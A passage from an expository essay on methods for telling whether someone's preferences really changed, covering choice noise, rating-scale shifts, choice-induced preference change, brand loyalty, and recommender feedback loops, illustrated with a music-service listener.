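| full | hungry | 56% | 82% | 7% |
| hungry | full | 44% | 69% | 0% |
| full | full | 26% | 62% | 8% |

When people ordered a snack for the following week, they took their future hunger into account, but their current hunger also affected what they chose. Among those who would be full when the snack came, 44% of those who were hungry when they ordered chose something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who were full.

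Delay also mattered. Even among people who were full both times, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70% when they could eat it at once. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. Suppose an unhealthy snack gives 100 units of benefit when eaten and 100 later, while a healthy one gives 25 when eaten and 200 later. Someone who counts all future benefits at half their value prefers the unhealthy snack if she can eat either one now, by 150 to 125. If both are a week away, she prefers the healthy one, by 112.5 to 100.

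### One preference or a change and a change back

Suppose an office worker wants an apple after lunch and a chocolate bar at five o'clock. We could say that she has one stable preference, for apples when full and chocolate when hungry, or that her preference changes during the afternoon and changes back after dinner. The Encyclopedia suggests treating such bodily changes as closely connected with preference changes, and Kanwal and Tran also say that preferences fluctuate with states like hunger.

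If she always makes the same choice in the same state, both descriptions can predict the same choices, and they differ only in how they record her preferences. A single table of what she wants when full and when hungry contains the same information as two separate rankings with a note of when each applies.

The descriptions can predict different choices when she is in one state and chooses for another. A single preference already includes what she wants to eat when full, so being hungry now shouldn't affect what she orders to eat after lunch next week. In the Amsterdam study, hunger did affect people's choices. It may have changed what they wanted for the following week, or they may have misjudged how they would feel, as Loewenstein's account implies. The observer could check for misjudgement by asking people beforehand how much they expect to enjoy each snack when full, then asking again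 once they are full.

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that stable preferences that depend on a person's state could produce the overall shift in Amsterdam, from about half of people choosing healthy snacks to about a fifth. Suppose that when the snack arrives, each person has a 20% chance of feeling stuffed and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units, and otherwise prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit. Someone who doesn't know in advance which it will be should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy snack's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, about half order healthy snacks. When the snacks arrive, about 30% of all people switch to an unhealthy one, and nobody switches the other way.

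This example relies on an uncommon but very strong craving for fruit, which I wouldn't expect to find in many offices. But the snack choices alone can't rule it out. They could do so only if everyone who had ordered a healthy snack preferred the unhealthy one when the snacks arrived, whatever state they were in, and between 18% and 38% of them kept the healthy snack. Strack and Taubinsky explain that an observer can learn more by pricing the options in something whose value to the person doesn't vary with her state, such as money in the distant future.

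If a state returns and the old choice doesn't, whether the preference has changed is no longer just a matter of description. If the office worker chose apples after lunch in March and chocolate after lunch in September, when she was just as full, then what she wants when full has changed. Someone could still claim that her preference is stable by inventing a "September mood", so the observer should define the relevant states without looking at her choices. For example, in a study described in the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, some participants fasted for ten hours and others ate within two hours of the test. The researchers then measured everyone's blood glucose and asked how hungry they felt.

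### Matching the occasion and waiting for the state to pass

To rule out timing and passing states, the music service should repeat the March choice at the same time of day, with the listener in the same state and the same delay before the music plays. The delay matters because choosing a song to hear now is different from adding one to next week's playlist. The service should also check her state directly where it can, because she may be relaxed at eight one evening and exhausted at eight the next. If she still picks folk at home in September, her running may explain the other picks, but if she picks metal at home too, running can't be the whole explanation.

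The observer can't always recreate the earlier state. If the listener is grieving in September, the observer has to wait until the grief has passed and repeat the test. If she then returns to folk, her September choices probably reflected her grief. If she still picks metal, grief may have started the change but is no longer a good explanation of why it continues.

He should also decide beforehand how long a shift must last to count. Hunger passes in hours, while a low mood can last for weeks, so checking again the next day could rule out hunger but not a low mood. The service might count a shift only if it appears in September and again in October and December, each time at home in the evening. Choosing the period after seeing the results would let the observer stop at whichever month gave the answer he wanted.

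A preference doesn't have to last for any minimum time. Someone can love a song for three days and then get sick of it, in which case her preference has changed twice. A three-month minimum would miss both changes, which may be fine for a study of lasting tastes but not for a service deciding what to play tomorrow. Waiting longer also gives prices, beliefs and the listener's circumstances more time to change, so the observer has to check them again each time the test is repeated.

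## Ruling out noise and changed use of the rating scale

Suppose the service repeats the March menu in September on the same terms, at the same time of day and with the listener in the same mood. She picks folk seven times out of ten in March and three times out of ten in September. Chance might still explain the difference. If she had a 50% chance of picking folk each time in both months, the two counts would differ by four or more about one time in nine.

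Ten choices give only a rough estimate of her underlying rate. At the 95% level, seven folk picks out of ten are consistent with any rate from about 35% to 93%, and three out of ten with any rate from about 7% to 65%. If she picked folk 14 times out of 20 and then 6 times out of 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

Ten choices a month can also be too few to reveal a real change. To keep false alarms to 5% or less, an observer needs a gap of at least five. If her rate really fell from 70% to 30%, he would see a gap that large only about 42% of the time. With twenty choices a month, he would need a gap of at least seven, and he would see one about 70% of the time.

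These figures treat each pick as independent, like a coin toss. If one metal song puts her in the mood for another, ten picks in one evening are weaker evidence than ten picks on ten evenings. It also matters whether the observer singled her out because her picks seemed to change. Among a thousand users whose chance of picking folk stays at one half, about 115 will show a gap of four or more by chance, and a service that searches its records for changed listeners will find them.

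### Noisier choices

The amount of noise can change too. In a logit model, the usual form of the noisy rationality described earlier, the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(A) − u(B))))

where λ is a scale factor that falls as choices get noisier. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's and λ is 1, a person chooses A 73% of the time. If λ falls to 0.2, she chooses A 55% of the time, though her taste is the same. The share approaches 50% as λ approaches 0, and λ is never negative, so in this model noise alone can't carry the share past 50%.

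Three folk picks out of ten could reflect either a reversal or noise. If the listener still slightly preferred folk in September but had begun choosing almost at random, she would pick it three times or fewer about 17% of the time.

With more than two options, noise can make a less-liked option look more popular. *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) explains that, in the extreme case, a person chooses every alternative equally often. Suppose a listener assigns folk, metal and silence utilities of 2, 1 and 0. When λ is 1, she picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. When more noise lowers λ to 0.2, the shares are 40%, 33% and 27%. An observer might think she now likes music less, since she chooses silence three times as often.

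Estimates of noise can differ a lot between two dates. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, the scale factor fell over three months from 2.5 to 0.3 for African-American patients and rose from 0.4 to 2.5 for white patients, though the study did not establish that these shifts were more than chance.

### Weights that move together

An observer can learn more if the songs differ in several features. A logit model then estimates a weight for each feature, but each estimate is really the weight multiplied by λ. Noisier choices therefore shrink every estimate in the same proportion. Suppose the service varies whether a track is live, whether the band is new to the listener, and the price:

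| What happened by September | Live | New band | Each extra dollar | Would pay for live | Would pay for new band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Her choices got noisier | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.0 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| She cares less about live music | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| She cares less about price | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The last two columns divide each feature's weight by the weight on price. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) explains that a pure change of scale cancels out of these ratios. If the listener would pay the same for each feature as in March, noise can explain her smaller weights. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that some researchers argue much of the apparent difference in taste *between* consumers is also a difference in scale.

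Unchanged ratios don't rule out every change of taste. If the listener came to care half as much about live music, new bands and money, her weights would halve just as they do when her choices get noisier, so a logit model can't distinguish the two.

### The two-stage test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for separating changes in taste from changes in noise. The observer fits one model to the March choices and another to the September choices. He then fits a joint model that uses the same weights for both months but lets λ differ. If the joint model fits significantly worse than the separate models, the weights did not all change by the same factor, and he concludes that tastes changed. If it fits about as well, he makes λ the same in both months too. A significantly worse fit then indicates that the noise changed.

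The listener's counts alone are not enough to run the test. Each month provides a single utility gap, first in favour of folk and then in favour of metal. Rescaling can turn any gap into any other gap of the same sign, so only the change of sign is evidence against noise. To run the test, the service would have to vary several features and collect many more than ten choices a month.

Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, applied the test to 172 people in central Germany. Each person chose one of three wind-power programmes in each of five choice sets, then repeated the exercise with the same sets eleven months later. People made the same choice 59% of the time. This rate can occur without any change in preferences, since someone whose chances of picking the three programmes were always 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% would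 also repeat 59% of her choices on average.

The first stage rejected equal tastes (a chi-square of 75.40), but only one of the eight amounts that Liebe and colleagues calculated people would pay for features of a programme had changed significantly. The amount people would pay each month to keep turbines 1,500 metres from homes instead of 750 metres fell from €1.90 to €0.93. Chance could easily produce one significant change among eight. The test result and the amounts may be compatible, because the test also covers people's general attitude to the programme that cost nothing, which isn't among the eight amounts. The amounts are also imprecise, so some real changes may have gone undetected.

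Liebe and colleagues also report that people chose less noisily the second time, with λ 1.08 times as large. This is doubtful. Letting λ differ raised the log-likelihood only from −1444.31 to −1444.13, which gives a chi-square of 0.36 when significance at the 5% level requires 3.84. (The reported t value of 7.49 looks like a test of whether the ratio is 0, when the question is whether it is 1.)

Retests can also make people look more stable than they are. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* found that people who agreed to a retest had already chosen more consistently in the first survey.

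Tastes may still have changed even if the first stage finds no difference. In *Discrete choice models*, Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) analysed a survey of 318 people about schemes to offset harm to marine wildlife, and separated out 68 who seemed to have chosen at random. The test did not reject the hypothesis that these 68 had the same tastes as the others (p = 0.08), because multiplying any set of weights by almost zero produces random choices. The test also found no difference in taste (p = 0.9995) in simulated data where one group gave no weight to two features that the other group cared about. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's rescaled weights so that readers can see which have become indistinguishable from zero.

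Conversely, a difference in tastes can prevent a test for a difference in noise. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* found that tastes differed between South Africa and Zimbabwe, so it could not test whether noise differed too.

If λ is close to zero in September, the observer therefore can't tell from this alone whether the listener's preference has changed. She may still prefer folk but be pressing buttons without looking, or she may no longer care which music she hears, which would be a change of preference. To find out, he could make the choice matter more, for example by playing her a full hour of whatever she picks. If she then starts choosing folk consistently, she had probably just been careless.

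### How far a rating has to move

Ratings contain noise as well. Suppose the listener rates folk 8 out of 10 in March and 6 in September. To judge whether the drop is more than error, the observer needs to know the ratings' reliability, which is the variance in people's true scores divided by the variance in their observed scores. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the same people twice and correlating their answers (test–retest reliability). If they ask again too soon, people may remember their first answers, and if they wait too long, real changes will lower the correlation.

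Individual scores can be unreliable even when the group average is stable. *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* measured attitudes to risk on four visits. Group averages did not differ significantly over time, but individuals' scores correlated across visits at only about 0.55 on average. The task may have measured each person imprecisely, or people may have changed in different directions.

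If ratings of folk have a standard deviation of 2 across users and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of one rating is 2 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.89. The difference between two ratings contains two errors, so its standard error is 0.89 × √2, or about 1.26. The reliable change index divides the observed change by this number, and a result beyond ±1.96 exceeds error at the 95% level, so the listener's rating would have to change by about 2.5 points. Her drop of 2 gives an index of about −1.6, so error could explain it. If she rated folk four times each month and the errors were independent, the threshold for a change in her monthly average would fall to about 1.2 points. About 5% of users whose liking hadn't changed would still pass it.

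The observer also has to allow for regression to the mean. Suppose the average rating is 5, and he follows the users who gave folk a 9 in March. Some of them rated it higher than they usually would, so their average true score is likely to be 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2. In September their ratings will average about 8.2 even if nobody has changed, and the service's keenest folk fans will seem to have cooled. He can avoid this by collecting two ratings in March, using one to pick the fans and the other as the starting point. (Researchers face a similar trap when they sort noisy ratings by what people chose.)

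### When an 8 no longer means the same thing

More ratings won't help if the listener has started to use the scale differently. Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift, which *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* defines as a change in people's frame of reference that hinders comparison of their scores over time. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three forms:

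- Recalibration is a change in internal standards. After a summer of superb folk concerts, the listener may give a 6 to a record she would once have given an 8, though she enjoys it as much as ever.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much different aspects count. She may come to care more about energy and less about lyrics.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what a term means to her. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of patients who, before treatment, had never considered bodily symptoms as part of depression.

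Frans Oort's method, published in 2005, looks for all three by testing measurement invariance, meaning whether questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way at both dates. Researchers ask many people several questions about the same thing and model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × underlying attitude + error.

They then compare models that hold more and more of this fixed over time. In *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury*, the first model requires only that the same questions relate to the same attitudes, and a failure suggests reconceptualisation. The next also keeps the loadings equal, and a worse fit suggests reprioritisation. The last adds equal thresholds between adjacent response options, which take the place of intercepts, and a worse fit suggests recalibration.

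This works only if some questions keep their meaning. Suppose the service's users answer three questions about folk and average 7 on each in March. If the September averages are 7, 7 and 5, people are probably using the scale differently for the third question. If they are 6, 6 and 6, the model's estimate of how much people like folk will fall, but it would fall just the same if everyone had started rating more harshly on all three questions.

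A retrospective pre-test, or then-test, asks people to rate again how they felt in the past, using their present standards. If the listener says in September that she would now rate her March liking for folk a 6, the observer compares that 6 with her current 6 and concludes that only her standards changed. But she may have forgotten how much she liked folk in March and assumed she had always felt as she does now. She would then give the same answers even though her liking had fallen.

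With an anchoring vignette, the observer describes someone who plays folk every day and travels to festivals, and asks the listener in both months to rate how much that person likes folk. This doesn't rely on her memory of herself. If this rating falls from 9 to 7 while her own falls from 8 to 6, she is probably rating more harshly. This assumes that she understands the description the same way both times and applies the same standards to other people as to herself.

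Researchers often find response shift when they look for it. *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies* reviewed 107 articles, 76 of which reported it. Then-tests found it in 32 of 41 uses and Oort's method in 26 of 35. These counts don't show how large the shifts were, and studies that found nothing may be less likely to be published. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* classes several statistical methods as group-level analyses, so an observer couldn't use them to decide whether one listener's standards had changed.

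Reprioritisation may be the change of preference the observer is looking for. Suppose the listener rates two songs for lyrics and energy in March and again in September, and her ratings don't change. Lyrics make up 70% of her overall judgement in March but only 30% in September.

| | Lyrics | Energy | Overall in March | Overall in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk song | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
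| Metal song | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Her preference has reversed because her priorities changed. A medical researcher testing whether a treatment worked may have good reason to correct for a change in priorities, but an observer who did so here would remove the reversal from his data.

A changed loading is only indirect evidence of new priorities, because it describes how answers to one question vary with the underlying attitude across a group. In some studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, people directly rate how important each part of life is to them. These ratings are closer to what the observer wants to know, though people can recalibrate them too.

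### Preferences made by asking

All these corrections assume that the listener has a preference which her answers report more or less accurately. Kanwal and Tran draw on research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when its description gave the chance of surviving rather than the equivalent chance of dying. The order of survey questions also affects answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet.

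So the observer should ask the listener in the same way both times. Ideally, he would use several kinds of question in both months, in random order, and check whether the shift appears in all of them. To test whether the March questions affected people's tastes, the service could question a random half of its users in both months and the other half only in September, then compare the September answers.

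If people construct their preferences, it is less clear what a change of preference would be. The listener may have had no ranking of folk and metal until the service asked for one in March, and she may have made another from scratch in September. In that case, no attitude lasted from March to September, so none could have changed.

People may have settled preferences that they discover through experience, or they may construct their preferences. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* points out that both views allow answers to vary over time, so unstable answers don't show which view is right. The effects of practice might be more informative. If people are discovering what they already prefer, their choices and prices should come to agree as they gain experience. If they are constructing their preferences, practice with one kind of question could make them consistent only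 on that kind.

A more persuasive answer adopts the functionalist view that a preference is a disposition, so it doesn't need a stored ranking. The listener can be disposed to construct one ranking in March and a different one in September, just as a musician who improvises can change style without having written anything down. The observer then has to say which kind of question brings out the new ranking, and he has better grounds for saying her preference changed if several kinds do.

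How much people construct their preferences when asked probably also depends on the subject. Someone who has never considered what she would pay to protect red kites from wind turbines has to work out an answer on the spot, whereas a listener choosing between two songs she has played for years has much less to work out.

Comparing answers to different kinds of question can also change how we describe a shift. Suppose that in March the listener chooses folk but offers more money for metal, and that in September she chooses metal and offers more for it. Her choices alone would show a reversal. But her March answers ranked the two genres inconsistently, so it would be more accurate to say that she had gained a preference for metal by September.

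## Telling whether a choice changed a preference or revealed it

Suppose the listener rates a folk song and a metal song both 7 out of 10. The service then lets her keep one, and she takes the metal song. A week later she rates it 8 and the folk song 6. Choosing the metal song may have made her like it more. Or she may have liked it more all along, in which case her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed.

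### The free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment in which people rated a set of items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated the items again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's to fall. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and measure it by adding the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall. The listener's spread is 1 + 1 = 2.

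The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who picks one of two attractive things has to accept the faults of the one she took and give up the merits of the other. She can ease the discomfort by coming to like her choice more and the alternative less. According to a rival account, self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by noticing what they do. The listener would infer from choosing the metal song that she prefers it.

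For fifty years, psychologists kept finding that ratings of chosen and rejected options spread apart after a choice, including in people with amnesia. Those people changed their ratings without remembering the choice, so reducing dissonance didn't seem to require explicit memory.

### How fixed preferences can appear to spread

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that this experiment can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose that the listener's true liking is 8 for the metal song and 6 for the folk song throughout, but errors in her first ratings brought both to 7. She will probably choose the metal song. Her second ratings will average 8 and 6, because the same errors are unlikely to happen twice, so the gap between her ratings will grow by an average of 2.

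The argument doesn't require her to choose the song she likes more every time. Suppose she does so three times out of four:

| She chooses | How often | Chosen song's rating | Rejected song's rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 75% | 7 to 8 | 7 to 6 | 2 |
| Folk | 25% | 7 to 6 | 7 to 8 | −2 |

The average spread is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. If she chose by tossing a coin, it would be 0.

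Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found that ratings of the chosen and rejected options spread further apart after close choices than after easy ones. This happens because an easy choice adds little to what the earlier ratings already showed. Psychologists had counted this pattern as evidence for dissonance theory, which predicts it because close choices should cause more discomfort.

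Comparing choosers with people who only rated the items twice doesn't solve the problem if researchers treat the groups differently. Researchers commonly dropped choosers who took the item they had first rated lower, about a quarter of all choosers. These people's ratings were the most likely to move the other way. The comparison group still included people like them, because nobody knew which item its members would have chosen.

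Chen and Risen found a similar error in a 2007 study of children and monkeys by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. A child who seemed to like stickers A, B and C equally chose A over B, and then chose between B and C. The researchers expected her to pick B half the time if her first choice had no effect. But she may have slightly preferred some stickers to others. Only three orders of preference put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of them, so if the orders are equally likely and she follows her preferences, she will pick B only a third of the time. Stable preferences could therefore explain why children picked B 37% of the time after choosing A, but 53% of the time when the experimenter gave them A.

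Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, though part of the result can be recovered. This weakens the claim that every such experiment must produce a false spread, but it doesn't affect the example above or the experiments in which Chen and Risen looked for a false spread directly.

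### Putting the choice last

Chen and Risen had students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of the students made this choice after the first ranking and before the second, and half made it after both. A choice can't affect a ranking that someone has already finished, so if the chosen print rose relative to the rejected one in the second group, that must come from what the choice reveals.

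| | Average spread in ranks, choice between the rankings | Average spread in ranks, choice after both |
|---|---|---|
| First study (40 students per group) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (50 students per group) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In both studies, the prints spread apart even when the choice came last. The first study found no significant difference between the groups. Its students made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters they picked, so the choice that mattered for the experiment may not have mattered much to them. In the second study, Chen and Risen told students they would receive the print they chose. The spread was one rank larger when the choice came between the rankings than when it came last (p = 0.06). If that difference is real, about half of the spread came from choosing, and the rest would have appeared without it.

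Chen and Risen also analysed their first study in the traditional way. They kept only the students who had chosen their 7th-ranked print between the two rankings, and compared them with everyone who had chosen after both rankings. The gap between the 7th and 9th prints grew by 1.36 ranks in the first group and, by my calculation, shrank by about 0.1 in the second. The difference was significant (p = 0.046), so researchers running an ordinary free-choice experiment would have reported a change of preference.

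The result also undermines the conclusion about amnesia. Students who hadn't chosen yet had no choice to remember, and their rankings spread too.

The comparison depends on the late choice being about as informative as the early one. In the first study this seems reasonable, because 30% of early choices and 28% of late ones went against the first ranking. Izuma and Murayama have more doubts about a 2012 study that used the same method, because its late choices came three years after the early ones, and people's choices may have become noisier or less noisy in that time. The 2012 study also didn't report a significant difference between the two conditions at the end of the three years, so it doesn't show how long the effect of a choice lasts.

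### Choices that people did not really make

Researchers can also make sure that the choice carries no information about taste. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate how happy they would be to spend a holiday in each of 80 places. They then told the participants that the names of two places would flash on a screen, too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to choose the left or the right one. Only meaningless symbols actually flashed. The screen then showed two places and marked the one on the side the person had picked.

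When people rated the places again, their ratings rose for the ones they thought they had chosen and didn't change for the rejected ones, though the difference between the two was not quite significant (p < 0.1). In two further experiments a computer openly made the choice, and ratings didn't change for either the chosen or the rejected places. An analysis of all three experiments together gave better evidence that ratings rose when people believed they had made the choice themselves (p < 0.01).

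The ratings were also forecasts of happiness, so they could change because people's beliefs changed. Someone who thinks she unconsciously chose Greece over Thailand has what looks like evidence that she would enjoy Greece more. Sharot and colleagues accept self-perception as one possible explanation. If it is right, people changed their beliefs about what they like, but not necessarily what they like.

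In one experiment, people tasted jams and chose a favourite, then justified a different choice after the experimenters secretly switched the jams. Psychologists call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) later tested whether it has lasting effects. The experimenters showed 40 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six pairs, people also explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those they claimed to have noticed only after being asked at the end.

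Everyone later chose again from all the pairs, this time with no swaps. People picked their original face again in 93.3% of normal trials but only 56.6% of swapped ones. When they finally rated the faces one at a time, their original choice scored higher than the other face in the pair by 1.2 points after a normal trial and by 0.2 after a swap. Existing tastes can't easily explain these differences, because the researchers had assigned the swaps at random.

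Another comparison in the study lacks that protection. People repeated their original choice 82.5% of the time after swaps they noticed, but only 43.8% of the time after swaps they missed. Missing the swap may have made people change their minds, but people who barely preferred one face to begin with were probably also less likely to notice a swap and more likely to choose differently the second time.

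Besides making people believe they had chosen the face they rejected, the swaps also led them to look closely at it and give reasons for liking it, either of which could make it more attractive. So Johansson and colleagues have good evidence that the whole procedure changed people's later choices, but not that the belief alone was enough to change them.

*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested the effect of choosing on preferences, without deceiving participants. One gamble paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first saw it beside a plainly worse gamble, such as one with a top prize of £4.50, and so chose the original. Others saw it beside a plainly better one and so rejected the original. Everyone then chose between the original and a new gamble that was better in some respects and worse in others. Participants did this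 for eight gambles and could win real money.

The analysis covered the 586 people who had always taken the plainly better gamble. On average, those who had earlier chosen the eight original gambles picked them over the new ones 6.05 times, compared with 6.02 times for those who had earlier rejected them (p = 0.37). The study had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so a smaller effect remains possible.

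This doesn't refute dissonance theory. Taking a gamble that is better in every way involves no conflict, and someone who took it for an extra 20 pence learns nothing about her tastes. The result does count against the idea that choosing something by itself makes people want it more. It also fits a pattern Kanwal and Tran draw from earlier research, that choices change preferences most often when initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

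### How large the effect is

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review, which did not deal with it, had estimated 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using corrected versions of the experiment. They estimated an effect of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that selective publication explained it. For comparison, the one-rank difference in Chen and Risen's second study is about 0.38 standard deviations.

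Choosing therefore does seem to shift later evaluations, though by less than psychologists once thought. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that specifically asked people to compare the items and found no evidence that choosing caused a change. The observer also can't infer from an average effect how much of one listener's spread came from her choice.

### Buying the same brand again

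Purchase records raise the same question on a larger scale. People who bought a brand last time are more likely to buy it this time. Buying it may have changed something that affects the next choice, which the economist James Heckman called true state dependence. Or the earlier purchase may only identify people who have always liked the brand, which he called spurious state dependence.

Imagine two towns where everyone buys either margarine A or margarine B each week. In the first town, tastes are fixed. Half the shoppers buy A 80% of the time, and the other half buy it 20% of the time. In the second town, everyone is alike and buys whatever they bought last week 68% of the time. Someone who bought A last week has a 68% chance of buying it again in either town. (In the first town, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2.) An observer who looks only at pairs of consecutive purchases can't tell the towns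 apart, but longer records can:

| Last two purchases | Chance of A next, fixed tastes | Chance of A next, buying matters |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 76% | 68% |
| B, then A | 50% | 68% |
| A, then B | 50% | 32% |
| B, then B | 24% | 32% |

If tastes are fixed, only the number of past purchases of A helps predict whether a shopper will buy A again, but if buying A affects later choices, the order of those purchases matters too. Order would also matter if shoppers had cravings for A that lasted a few weeks and then passed, whatever they bought. Economists call these cravings autocorrelated taste shocks.

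Price promotions help because they give people a reason to buy A other than liking it. Suppose a shop offers a discount on A to a random 1,000 of its 2,000 customers, and 500 of them buy A, as do 300 of the others. The next week everyone pays the normal price. If buying A has no effect, about 300 people in each group will buy it. If buying A once raises a person's chance of buying it the next week by 20 percentage points, the 200 extra buyers will lead to about 40 more purchases in the discount group than in the other.

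The observer has to compare all the customers in each group. If he compared only those who bought A in the first week, he would be sorting people by their choices again. The discount attracts people who like A less, so those who bought it at a discount would probably buy it again less often than those who paid full price, and he might conclude that buying A at a discount had made people like it less. Real promotions are harder to interpret than this one, because shops often time them to match demand, and customers who stock up during a sale may not need margarine the following week.

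Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Their model of brand choice let tastes vary very flexibly between households, which made them less likely to mistake existing differences in taste for an effect of the last purchase. Past purchases still made people more likely to choose the same brand, and autocorrelated taste shocks did not explain this. They concluded that at least part of the inertia was true state dependence, meaning an effect of the earlier purchase itself.

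Dubé and colleagues then considered three reasons why having bought a brand could make people more likely to buy it again. Under loyalty, buying or consuming a brand makes people prefer it. Under search, people stay with a brand because finding out about the alternatives takes effort. Under learning, they stay because they know what the brand is like and are less sure about the others. These explanations can predict different behaviour. For instance, learning should matter less once a shopper has tried all the brands several times, whereas loyalty needn't fade. The data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning, which counts against two explanations in which people's tastes stay the same.

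Loyalty in this sense is not quite a change of taste. Suppose that margarine B is worth 30 cents more to a shopper than A, and that whichever brand she bought last is worth an extra 50 cents to her. She has been buying B, so she will switch only if A is more than 80 cents cheaper. If she buys A at a 90-cent discount, she will keep buying it at the normal price, because the extra 50 cents now applies to A.

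If a shopper keeps buying brand A, one could equally say that she has come to prefer it or that she has always liked brand B slightly better and disliked switching. Dubé and colleagues treat a bonus for the brand bought last and a psychological cost of changing brands as equivalent descriptions of what people do. A blind tasting could help tell the two explanations apart. If she still likes the taste of B better, her purchases of A reflect a reluctance to switch more than a new liking for A.

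The size of such a bonus is hard to estimate because most records begin long after people started shopping. The first recorded purchase already reflects both a household's tastes and years of earlier purchases. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that simple ways of handling this missing history can bias the estimated effect of past purchases even when the record is fairly long. The bias can reach a factor of 2 to 2.5.

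### Sorting people and measuring their change

A study should not use the same noisy choice or rating both to sort people and to measure how they changed. As with regression to the mean, the service can collect a second pair of ratings before the choice and measure change from those. If her liking stays at 8 and 6, both that pair and the ratings after her choice will average 8 and 6. The false spread disappears, as long as the errors in the extra ratings are unrelated to her choice. A passing mood for metal could break that condition by affecting both.

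The rule also applies to exclusions. Izuma and Murayama discuss an experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that used two equally rated items but never asked people to choose between them. It paired one with something people had rated higher, so that they would probably reject it, and the other with something they had rated lower, so that they would probably choose it. But the main analysis excluded unexpected choices, which reintroduced information about people's tastes. A second analysis is better evidence because it kept every choice and classified the items by whether the ratings predicted people would choose or reject them. It still found a change.

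To find out whether listening to a metal album makes people like metal more, the service could give the album free to a random half of its users, rather than just following those who decided to play it. It could later compare everyone in that half, including people who ignored the gift, with everyone in the other half. This would measure the effect of being given the album, which could be small if only a few people played it, even if listening had changed their taste a great deal.

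The service's data also omit some choices. Suppose the listener plays 70 folk songs and 30 metal songs in March, all on the service. In September she plays the same numbers, but 40 of the folk songs are on vinyl at home. The service logs 30 of each, so folk appears to have fallen from 70% of her listening to 50%. A diary of everything she plays would show no change, as long as she remembered to include the vinyl.

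A group's average preference can also change because its membership changes. If many folk fans cancel their subscriptions over the summer, the remaining users will like metal more on average, even if nobody's taste has changed. The service could check by comparing the September users' answers with the ones they gave in March, but it would also have to contact the people who left to find out whether their tastes had changed.

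## Testing whether a recommender or AI assistant changed its users' preferences

According to Kanwal and Tran, YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. A log of that weekend would show her playing more and more songs by one band. But YouTube selects what to show her partly based on what she has already played, so the log could look the same even if her taste hadn't changed.

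Suppose a listener doesn't care what she hears and picks at random from the songs on her screen. In March, three in ten of those songs are metal, so metal makes up about 30% of what she plays. By chance she plays several metal songs in a row, which raises the service's estimate of her taste for metal, and by September half the songs on her screen are metal. Metal now makes up about 50% of what she plays, although she still has no preference for it.

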